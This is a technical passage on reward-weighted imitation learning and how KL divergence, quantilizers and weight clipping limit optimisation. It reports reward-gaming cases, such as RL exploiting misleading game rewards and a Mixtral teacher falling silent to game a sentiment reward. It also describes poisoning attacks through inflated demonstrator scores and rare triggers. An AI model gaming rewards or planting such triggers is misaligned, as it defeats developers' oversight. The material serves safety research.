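With scaled advantages, a tenfold change in temperature moved the success rate by only about three points. Raw advantages gave lower success rates at every setting, and also did worse than the same training with equal weights, which reached 55.9% in a separate run.

Tang and colleagues attribute this to raw weights that concentrate on too few examples. That explanation fits the lowest temperature better than the highest. The reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so a true advantage lies between −1 and 1. At β = 1, then, no weight should be more than about 7.4 times another. The scaled weights at β = 0.33 vary more than that, yet they did best. Either the critic's estimates were far outside the possible range or something else went wrong in the runs with raw weights.

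Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues (2022) found in *LAPO* that performance suffered when the temperature was too high or too low, and that each task needed its own setting. They replaced the exponential with a weight of 0.9 for actions with positive advantages and 0.1 for the rest. If half of the actions have positive advantages, the KL divergence of the weighted distribution from the unweighted one is 0.37 nats. It can't exceed about 0.57 nats, whatever fraction of actions has positive advantages.

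They also varied the larger weight, keeping the sum of the two weights at 1. Compared with equal weights of 0.5, a larger weight of 0.7 raised the average score on 11 of 12 tasks. Increasing it from 0.9 to 0.99 raised the average score on five tasks and lowered it on seven, although many of the confidence intervals were wide.

Theory also gives a reason to expect a middle range of temperatures to work best. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata et al., 2026) analyses a network that learns a reward depending on one hidden direction in its input. While the network is still finding that direction, too low a temperature makes it concentrate on a few misleading examples, and too high a temperature weakens the signal, so more examples are needed. Once the network has found the direction, a lower temperature makes the resulting policy select more strongly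 for reward but also amplifies the remaining errors. The range of suitable temperatures is therefore limited, and it is narrower if the training weights come from an imperfect stand-in for the reward.

### What sweeps cannot show about safety

Developers normally score each policy in a sweep with the same reward they used to weight its training data. If that reward has a flaw, a policy that exploits it will look like an improvement. In the four-action case with a worthless shortcut, a developer who saw only the reward would prefer β = 0.5 to β = 1, although the true value at β = 0.5 is about half as high.

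A reward can also miss a fault entirely, and then no temperature will remove it. Tang and colleagues marked the faulty stretches in 70 successful human demonstrations of a robot inserting a tube. Hesitations fell in the half of their demonstration with lower estimated advantages 71% of the time, detours 64%, and jerky movements 51%, about what chance would give. The critic was trained only on whether the task succeeded, and jerky movements had little effect on success. Reweighting by its advantages would therefore do little to make the robot move smoothly, although smoothness could matter to people standing nearby.

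Sweeps are also too small to catch rare behaviour. In the simulations, Tang and colleagues tested each policy in 20 episodes for each task and training run, or 60 episodes per task. A fault that occurs in one episode in a hundred has a 55% chance of not appearing in 60 episodes.

### Estimating the nats from the weights

The weights themselves give an estimate of how much selection a training run applied. For N demonstrations with weights w_i, divide each weight by the total to get normalised weights p_i, which sum to one. Their entropy is H = −Σ p_i log p_i, and the estimate is

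estimated KL = log N − H.

The estimate is log N minus the entropy of the normalized weights, where N is the number of demonstrations. It equals the exact KL divergence of the weighted data from the unweighted data when each demonstration is counted as a separate item. It is zero when all the weights are equal and reaches its maximum, log N, when one demonstration has all the weight. The calculation should use the training weights after any clipping or rescaling.

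AWR's buffer holds 50,000 steps, so the log N cap is 10.8 nats. Even without weight clipping, no reweighting of the buffer could reach the 200 nats that the Gaussian formula gave earlier.

Dividing the weights by their total within each batch can lower the cap further. Training then effectively imitates data with the same distribution as soft best-of-n sampling, with n equal to the batch size. With batches of 256, the cap is log 256, or 5.5 nats, however large the dataset is.

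Effective sample size is a related measure, defined as

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

It equals N when the weights are equal and 1 when a single demonstration has all the weight. For the hundred demonstrations of the four-action case, the two measures are as follows:

| Temperature β | Estimated KL (nats) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.025 | 95 |
| 2 | 0.115 | 77 |
| 1 | 0.595 | 25 |
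| 0.5 | 2.87 | 2.1 |
| 0.25 | 4.55 | 1.01 |

The estimates match the true divergences because these hundred demonstrations have exactly the base policy's proportions. ESS is more sensitive than the KL estimate to a few large weights, and it never exceeds N × exp(−estimated KL), which is 55 at β = 1. Tang and colleagues prove that their scaled weights keep the ESS of every batch of 256 above about 46, whatever values the critic outputs. This guarantee limits how concentrated the weights can be, but the critic's errors may still put large weights on the wrong actions.

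In a random sample, the estimate can be too high or too low. Phan and colleagues prove that its expected value exceeds the true divergence by less than log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any sample size. Their proof requires only that the true divergence is finite and that the two distributions cover the same outcomes, so it applies even when the weights have no upper limit. An exhaustive search for bad cases suggests that the largest possible excess is closer to 0.15 nats.

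The theorem sets no limit in the other direction, and with small samples the estimate is often too low. At β = 1, the ten demonstrations without a D give an estimate of 0.32 nats, but the true value is 0.595. Their effective sample size of 5.7 out of 10 looks adequate because neither measure reflects high-scoring actions missing from the sample. Replacing one of the two Cs with a D raises the estimate to 1.19 nats and lowers the effective sample size to 1.8.

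Phan and colleagues also tested the estimate in their experiment with eight outcomes and four arrangements of rewards. With so few outcomes, they could calculate the divergence of soft best-of-n sampling exactly and compare it with the average estimate from 50,000 random sets of n draws. The average closely followed the exact value in all four arrangements.

The expected estimate is provably never below the divergence of soft best-of-n sampling, so a developer who uses that method can average the estimate over several sets of draws to get an approximate upper limit on the divergence. In further tests with true divergences from 1 to 12 nats, averaging 16 sets was enough for a dependable limit, and averaging 64 sets came very close to the expected value.

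### From the weights to the trained network

A network trained on weighted data may end up nearer to the base policy than the weights suggest, or much further away. One reason it may be nearer is that the weights can vary for reasons unrelated to the action, such as luck. Tang and colleagues tested an extreme case by randomly shuffling the advantages among the examples, which left the sizes of the weights unchanged but broke their connection with the actions. The success rate fell from 62.2% to 55.3%, about the same as with equal weights, even though the shuffled run applied about as much selection as the original when measured by the entropy of the weights.

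The form of the policy can add divergence that doesn't come from the reward. In their football experiments, Wang and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.4 to the recorded actions, but the learned policy always had a standard deviation of 0.2. They note that this may partly explain why even plain imitation performed differently from the players it copied. Narrowing a Gaussian from 0.4 to 0.2 around the same mean gives a divergence of 0.32 nats, or 0.64 for an action with two such components.

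The training loss can also affect how far the policy diverges from the original. AWLS minimises the squared distance between generated and demonstrated movements, because the likelihood of a movement is too hard to compute for this type of policy. Tang and colleagues point out that this is not equivalent to weighted maximum likelihood. It tends to make different noise inputs produce similar movements. Their method kept about 46% of the original policy's variety, while a version that replaced the noise instead of adjusting it kept 0.05%. A policy that loses that much variety can have a very large divergence from the original, even though its weights applied at most about one nat of selection.

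The trained network therefore has to be measured separately. The most direct way is to sample actions from it and average the log of the ratio of its probability for each action to the base policy's. The demonstrators' probabilities are rarely known, but those of a second network, trained in the same way on the same data with equal weights, can be used instead. Both networks share most of the distortions caused by the form of the policy, so the difference between them is mainly due to the weights. Even after several rounds of training, the second network should imitate the original demonstrations, not those from the previous round.

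## What a count of nats limits and what it does not

Measuring the KL divergence between a trained policy and its base policy gives a developer an upper limit on how common any given behaviour can become. The limit holds regardless of the reward or how the training went, but it can be too high to be reassuring, and it depends on having the right base policy.

### Ceilings on the probability of an event

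Take any event, such as breaking the rules, that has probability p under the base policy and s under the new one. The chain rule splits the KL divergence between the policies into the divergence between the two yes-or-no probabilities and the divergence that remains once we know whether the event happened. The second part cannot be negative, so

s log(s/p) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(π || π0).

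This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which says that discarding detail never increases a divergence. In the four-action case, the demonstrators take the shortcut D with p = 0.01, and the tilted policy at β = 1 has a divergence of 0.595 nats. Trying s = 0.25 gives

0.25 × log 25 + 0.75 × log(0.75/0.99) = 0.805 − 0.208 = 0.597,

which is just over 0.595. No policy within 0.595 nats of these demonstrators can therefore take D more than about 25% of the time. The tilted policy takes it 17% of the time, because it spends some of its divergence on moving from A to C.

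The same calculation gives these ceilings for other events:

| Base probability | 0.1 nats | 0.595 nats | 2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 25% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 10% | 28% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 5.9% | 18% |

An event that the base policy never produces stays impossible at any finite divergence. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, regard this as a reason to prefer KL to total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. They prove that if a developer limits total variation, only reward-maximising actions gain probability, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. The tilted policy at β = 1 has a total variation distance of 0.40 from the demonstrators. The highest-reward policy within that distance takes D 41% of the time, and would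 still take it about 40% of the time if the demonstrators had taken D only once in a million times.

The KL ceilings fall slowly, however, as the event becomes rarer. Making an event with base probability p certain takes log(1/p) nats, so each tenfold reduction in p adds only 2.3 nats to the requirement. We also can't measure a very small p directly. If a behaviour never appears in 100,000 demonstrations, its base probability is probably below 3 in 100,000, but a KL divergence of 0.595 nats could still raise a probability of that size to about 8.5%.

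The total divergence limits how much behaviour can change over a whole episode. A policy can reach a total of 10 nats through barely noticeable changes at each of 100 steps. At that total, any course of action that the demonstrators would follow in one episode out of exp(10), or about 22,000, could become the normal one.

### Averages and worst cases

KL averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it can be modest even when a rare action becomes far more likely. At β = 1, the KL is 0.595 nats and D becomes exp(4)/3.265 = 16.7 times as likely. With the same KL, an event can rise from one in a million to the 5.9% ceiling, which makes it 59,000 times as likely.

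When rewards have no upper limit, there is also no limit on how much more likely the reweighting can make an action. For a Gaussian reward with β equal to its standard deviation, the divergence is only half a nat, but an action whose reward is x standard deviations above the mean becomes exp(x − 0.5) times as likely. That is 90 times as likely at five standard deviations and over 13,000 times at ten.

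A stricter measure than KL divergence averages the ratio π(a)/π0(a) instead of its logarithm. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* calls this average, Σ π(a)²/π0(a), the coverage and uses it to describe how well the base policy covers what the new policy does. In the four-action case at β = 1, the coverage is 4.02. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, s is at most the square root of coverage times p, which limits D's probability to 20%. The improvement over the KL limit is much larger for very rare events. With the same coverage, an event with a base probability of one in a million can reach at most 0.2%.

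### Quantilizers and hidden costs

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed controlling the largest ratio directly. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by reward and samples from the top fraction q, keeping the base policy's own proportions. This is the hard filter described earlier, with a divergence of log(1/q). At q ≈ 0.55 it has the same 0.595 nats as the tilt, but it makes no action more than 1.81 times as likely. (In the four-action case the cut-off would split the As, which all tie. Matching 0.595 nats there takes q ≈ 0.51, and the largest ratio is 1.96.)

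Taylor's 2016 paper draws a guarantee from this. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative and that the reward leaves out. Since the quantilizer takes each action at most 1/q times as often as the base policy does,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost of the base policy)/q.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that relying on the top 10% of actions causes at most ten times as much expected harm as relying on the base policy, and relying on the top 1% causes at most a hundred times as much. These limits hold even if the developer doesn't know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

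The tilt has no such guarantee at a fixed number of nats. If all the hidden cost lies on D, the tilted policy at β = 1 has 16.7 times the demonstrators' expected cost, while the quantilizer with the same divergence has about twice their cost. If the reward is Gaussian and a hidden cost grows fast enough with it, the cost can have a finite average under the base policy and an infinite average under a half-nat tilt. However, KL limits expected cost when the cost of a single action has a known maximum. If the demonstrators' average cost is 1% of that maximum, then by the same calculation as for events, a policy with a divergence of 0.595 nats from theirs has an average cost of at most 25% of the maximum.

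*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that quantilizing is the best strategy against an unknown cost of this kind. If a policy makes some action t times as likely as the base policy does, the entire hidden cost might lie on that action, so the policy can guarantee only that its cost is at most t times the base cost. Among policies that make no action more than t times as likely, the quantilizer with q = 1/t gets the most reward.

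The choice of q then depends on how fast the reward rises compared with the possible cost. Suppose D has a hidden cost of 4, which makes it worthless, and the developer knows only that the demonstrators' average hidden cost is 0.04. The guaranteed value is the mean reward minus 0.04/q:

| Fraction kept, q | Mean reward | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
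| 0.5 | 1.44 | 0.08 | 1.36 |
| 0.2 | 2.10 | 0.20 | 1.90 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.40 | 1.80 |
| 0.01 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

The best choice keeps C and D, with a divergence of 1.61 nats and a D share of 5%. The tilted policy that an earlier section compared with best-of-19 has almost the same divergence, but its average true value is only 0.92. If the reward had been nearly flat, plain imitation would have been best, as *when to use quantilization* points out, because accepting a higher possible cost would have gained little.

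Carey also shows that the guarantee holds only if the part of the value missing from the reward has an upper limit. Without that limit, a quantilizer may filter out actions with arbitrarily large hidden benefits, and only exact imitation has any guarantee. If instead each action's hidden loss has a known maximum, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or always taking the highest-scoring action.

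Carey's experiments used three games with deliberately misleading rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to move forward and stay upright. Reinforcement learning exploited the reward in all three games and did badly on the real aim. The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including Video Pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The guarantee covers the exact filtered distribution, but the networks had to learn from samples of it, and 1% of the 3,835 hopping demonstrations is only about 38.

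MIRI mentions repeated decisions as another weakness. Probability ratios multiply across independent choices, so ten choices at q = 0.55 can make a particular sequence nearly 400 times as likely.

### Clipping the weights

Weight clipping gives exponential weighting a similar guarantee. If W is the cap and Zc is the average weight after clipping, the fitted policy multiplies each action's probability by its clipped weight divided by Zc. No ratio can exceed

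W/Zc,

and the expected value of any hidden cost is at most W/Zc times the base policy's.

In the four-action case at β = 1, capping weights at exp(2), or 7.39, reduces D's weight from 54.6 to 7.39 and doesn't change the weights of A, B and C. The average clipped weight is 2.79, so the largest ratio is about 2.6. D's share falls from 17% to 2.6%, and the divergence falls from 0.595 to 0.32 nats. The mean reward also falls, from 1.78 to 1.40, but if D is worthless, the average true value rises from 1.11 to 1.30.

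Clipping also gives the optimal policy when a developer maximises the penalised objective, which subtracts β per nat of divergence, and forbids any ratio above a limit Λ. Setting the derivative to zero for each action shows that the optimal policy's ratio is exp(r/β)/Zc where that is below Λ, and Λ everywhere else. This is the clipped policy with W = ΛZc. If β goes to zero while Λ stays fixed at 1/q, the result is a quantilizer.

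The cap alone does not determine the guarantee, because Zc varies from state to state. With advantage-weighted regression's published cap of 20 and temperature of 0.05, half of the demonstrators' actions in the four-action case reach the cap, Zc is about 10, and no action becomes more than about twice as likely. But in a state where 99% of actions have an advantage of −0.15 and the other 1% reach the cap, Zc is only 0.25, and the rare actions become 80 times as likely. A developer who wants a guarantee therefore has to estimate W/Zc in each state, or at least in the states that matter.

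The guarantee also covers only the reweighted distribution. A network that fits it badly can exceed the limit.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

A wrong reward can be described in terms of hidden costs, or it can be written as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error. Kwa and colleagues find that staying close to the base policy may or may not prevent the error from doing harm, depending on how often very large errors occur.

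As an earlier section explained, when rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have enormous mean reward at almost no divergence from the base policy. Kwa and colleagues add that if the true value V is light-tailed, a policy's average V must approach the base policy's as the divergence goes to zero, even if V and the error X are not independent. So if the heavy tail comes from the errors, all the apparent improvement in such a policy is error. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

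The outcome is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. The exponential weight factorises as exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), where V is the true value and X is the error, so tilting by the flawed reward changes the distribution of V exactly as tilting by the true value would, and the error only adds divergence that doesn't improve V. If V and X are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, a tilt at β = 1 raises the mean of each by 1 and has a divergence of 1 nat, half of which comes from the error. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light-tailed, independent errors, the average of V grows without limit as the temperature falls, provided V has no upper limit.

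The effect of filtering, where the learner keeps only outcomes with U above a threshold, also depends on the tails of the errors. Under slightly stronger assumptions, including independence, the average true value of the kept outcomes returns to its original level as the threshold rises if the errors are heavy-tailed, but grows without limit if they are light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model were approximately normal, though one reward model's scores for random strings were harder to classify. They also searched for high-scoring strings. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would diverge by about 13 nats for a gain of less than 0.03 in mean reward. This suggests that the reward models have light tails, although the search covered a tiny part of the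 possible strings.

Light-tailed errors do not guarantee that strong optimisation raises true value, because the independence assumption is probably false. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall under strong optimisation. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, V is Gaussian and the reward is correct on average for every value of V, but large errors occur only when V is between −1 and 1. The highest scores then come almost entirely from that range, so even very strict selection cannot raise the average true value above 1. The error in scoring the shortcut D is also dependent, because it occurs on exactly the action that is worthless.

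Kwa and colleagues point out that the disastrous low-divergence policies are only one of many families of high-reward policies, so training may not find them. Weighted imitation of recorded data is especially unlikely to find them. With 10,000 demonstrations and the 1/x² tail of the earlier example, the highest reward would typically be about 100 and the next about 70. At β = 1, nearly all the weight would fall on one demonstration, and the KL estimated from the weights would be close to log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, which is an obvious warning sign.

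A bounded reward removes the problem, and clipping the weights has the same effect. But clipping can introduce another error if the true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system whose real profits and losses are occasionally huge. Clipped rewards would give the system no incentive to account for these rare cases.

### When the base policy is itself a model

The bounds so far compare the trained policy with the demonstrators. In practice, developers compare it with a network trained to imitate the demonstrators, and Cohen and colleagues argue that this substitution can remove most of the protection the bounds provide.

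KL divergences do not satisfy a triangle inequality. Plain imitation makes KL(demonstrators || imitator) small, and a KL limit makes KL(new policy || imitator) small, but KL(new policy || demonstrators) may still be infinite. Suppose the demonstrators never do something and the imitator does it one time in a thousand. This adds only 0.001 nats to KL(demonstrators || imitator), but a policy 0.595 nats from the imitator could do it nearly 15% of the time.

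A single round of exact weighting on human demonstrations does not directly reward an action that appears in none of them. The danger of rewarding such an action arises when the next round draws its demonstrations from the trained network, or when a developer optimises the network against the reward with a KL penalty.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, Solomonoff induction. It considers every computable predictor, gives a predictor whose program is n bits long a prior weight of about 2^−n, and updates by Bayes' rule on the demonstrators' actions. The argument runs as follows:

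1. Choose an event that has never happened, such as the first occurrence of some new situation.
2. For every predictor, there is a twin that makes identical predictions until the event and pursues high reward afterwards.
3. The twin's program is only slightly longer, because describing the event, the reward and a search for good plans takes few bits. With k extra bits, its prior weight is at least 2^−k times the original's.
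4. The data cannot lower the twin's weight relative to the original's, because the two have agreed on everything so far.

When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking plan a probability of at least about 2^−k. A policy that follows the plan diverges from the imitator by at most 0.69 nats for each of the k extra bits, or about 14 nats for 20 bits, even if the demonstrators would never act that way. This limit does not depend on how long the policy acts. More training data helps only by making unprecedented events harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

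They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, playing a teacher in conversation with a student. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. Reinforcement learning had a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then replied with nothing too, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, and the shorter turns left room for more replies. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. An automated judge preferred the original model's conversations to those from the 20-nat budget 89% of the time, and to those from a 10-nat budget 85% of the time.

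Longer conversations with the same budget had at least as high a proportion of empty turns as shorter ones, although their divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor total divergence.

The experiment supports the theorem only in part. It could not use Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable, and silence was not a policy that a powerful planner had found by searching for the highest reward. Ten nats of KL divergence is also enough to make a behaviour with a base probability of 1 in 22,000 certain, so even a perfect imitator could be heavily biased towards silence if real teachers behaved that way often enough. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that they do, which is reasonable, but they did not measure it. The runs do show that a policy can switch an imitator into a simple, repetitive pattern with little KL divergence.

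The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model gives a violation a probability of 1% and another gives it 0.01%, the imitator uses 0.01%. A budget of 0.595 nats then limits the probability of a violation to 10%, instead of the 25% it would allow if the imitator used 1%. If the true model is in the set, any policy within the budget of the pessimistic imitator is also within that budget of the real demonstrators.

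The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the system asks a human for help with the remaining probability. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) introduced this imitator and proves that the imitator's total divergence from the demonstrator grows no faster than the number of steps to the power two thirds, so the average per step goes to zero. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute the imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained networks might approximate the set of models, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might miss the same possibility.

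### Calibrating the temperature against true outcomes

A developer who can check some outcomes properly can use those checks to set the temperature. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice science questions with pictures. They gave a vision-language model an artificial reward that favoured the correct answer only some of the time, then used 200 questions with known answers to choose how strongly to weight it. Without the reward, the model answered 63% correctly.

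As the reward became less accurate, the best inverse temperature fell, reaching zero when the reward was right 40% of the time or less. At zero, the reward had no effect and the calibrated policy matched the base model. A policy that simply followed the reward would have been only as accurate as the reward. When Wang and colleagues also allowed negative weights, accuracy improved again for very poor rewards, because a reward that is usually wrong helps rule out answers.

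The method's second setting, α, is the power to which it raises the base policy's probabilities. In the four-action case, squaring the probabilities and then tilting at β = 1 reduces D's share to 0.7%, below the demonstrators' 1%. But this tempering suppresses all rare actions, including good ones.

Calibration, like a temperature sweep, can miss rare faults because it corrects only those that appear in the checked sample. Without calibration data, softer selection is a cruder precaution. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* found that a poor reward did less damage under soft best-of-n than under ordinary best-of-n.

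### Imitation or optimisation?

Carey describes quantilizing as running from imitation at q = 1 to optimisation as q goes to zero, and lowering the temperature moves exponential weighting over the same range. One way to place a policy on this range is by how often its choices would match the demonstrators' if their random choices were coordinated to agree as often as possible. This rate is one minus the total variation distance. In the four-action case it is 91% at β = 4, 60% at β = 1 and 26% at β = 0.5.

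"Imitation" is a fair description of a single decision at β = 4 but a misleading one at β = 0.5, even though the policy still takes only actions that demonstrators took. People who hear that a system imitates humans will probably assume that it does roughly what humans usually do, not just that it sticks to things some human has done. "Optimisation restricted to demonstrated behaviour" would be a more accurate name for the low-temperature case.

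### Malicious demonstrators and gamed scores

Plain imitation copies malicious demonstrators in proportion to their numbers. Reward weighting can reduce this copying if harmful actions receive lower rewards. At β = 1 in the four-action case, any action with a reward of 0 becomes 0.31 times as likely as under plain imitation.

The outcome is very different if the saboteurs can earn high scores. Suppose the 1% of demonstrations that take D come from an attacker who finds a way to raise their score from 4 to 8. At β = 1, the policy then takes D 92% of the time. To control half of the policy's actions, the attacker needs a score of 5.6 with 1% of the demonstrations, and only 14.8 with one in a million. Each tenfold reduction in the attacker's share raises the required score by just 2.3β.

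Clipping breaks this relationship. With weights capped at exp(2), D's share is 2.6% whether its score is 4, 8 or 800. Repeated rounds with the same cap raise the share, but never above 5%, because C also reaches the cap and is always nineteen times as common as D. This limit depends on enough honest demonstrations reaching the cap. If they all scored well below it, the attacker's share would keep growing from round to round.

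Random selection among high scorers helps for the same reason. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent that can stay in any state, where a few corrupt states report false rewards. An agent that always chooses the highest reported reward could stay in a corrupt state permanently. If at most 0.1% of the states are corrupt, choosing at random among all those with a reported reward above about 0.97 limits the average loss to about 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound relies on many states being truly good, so that corrupt ones are a small share of those the agent chooses from.

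An attacker can also target a rare situation. If a trigger appears in one state out of 10,000 and the policy always takes D there, the divergence in that state is 4.61 nats, but it adds less than 0.0005 nats to the average over states. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by limiting the largest divergence over everything the policy might observe. A developer cannot test every possible observation, but can at least report the highest divergence found in any state as well as the average.
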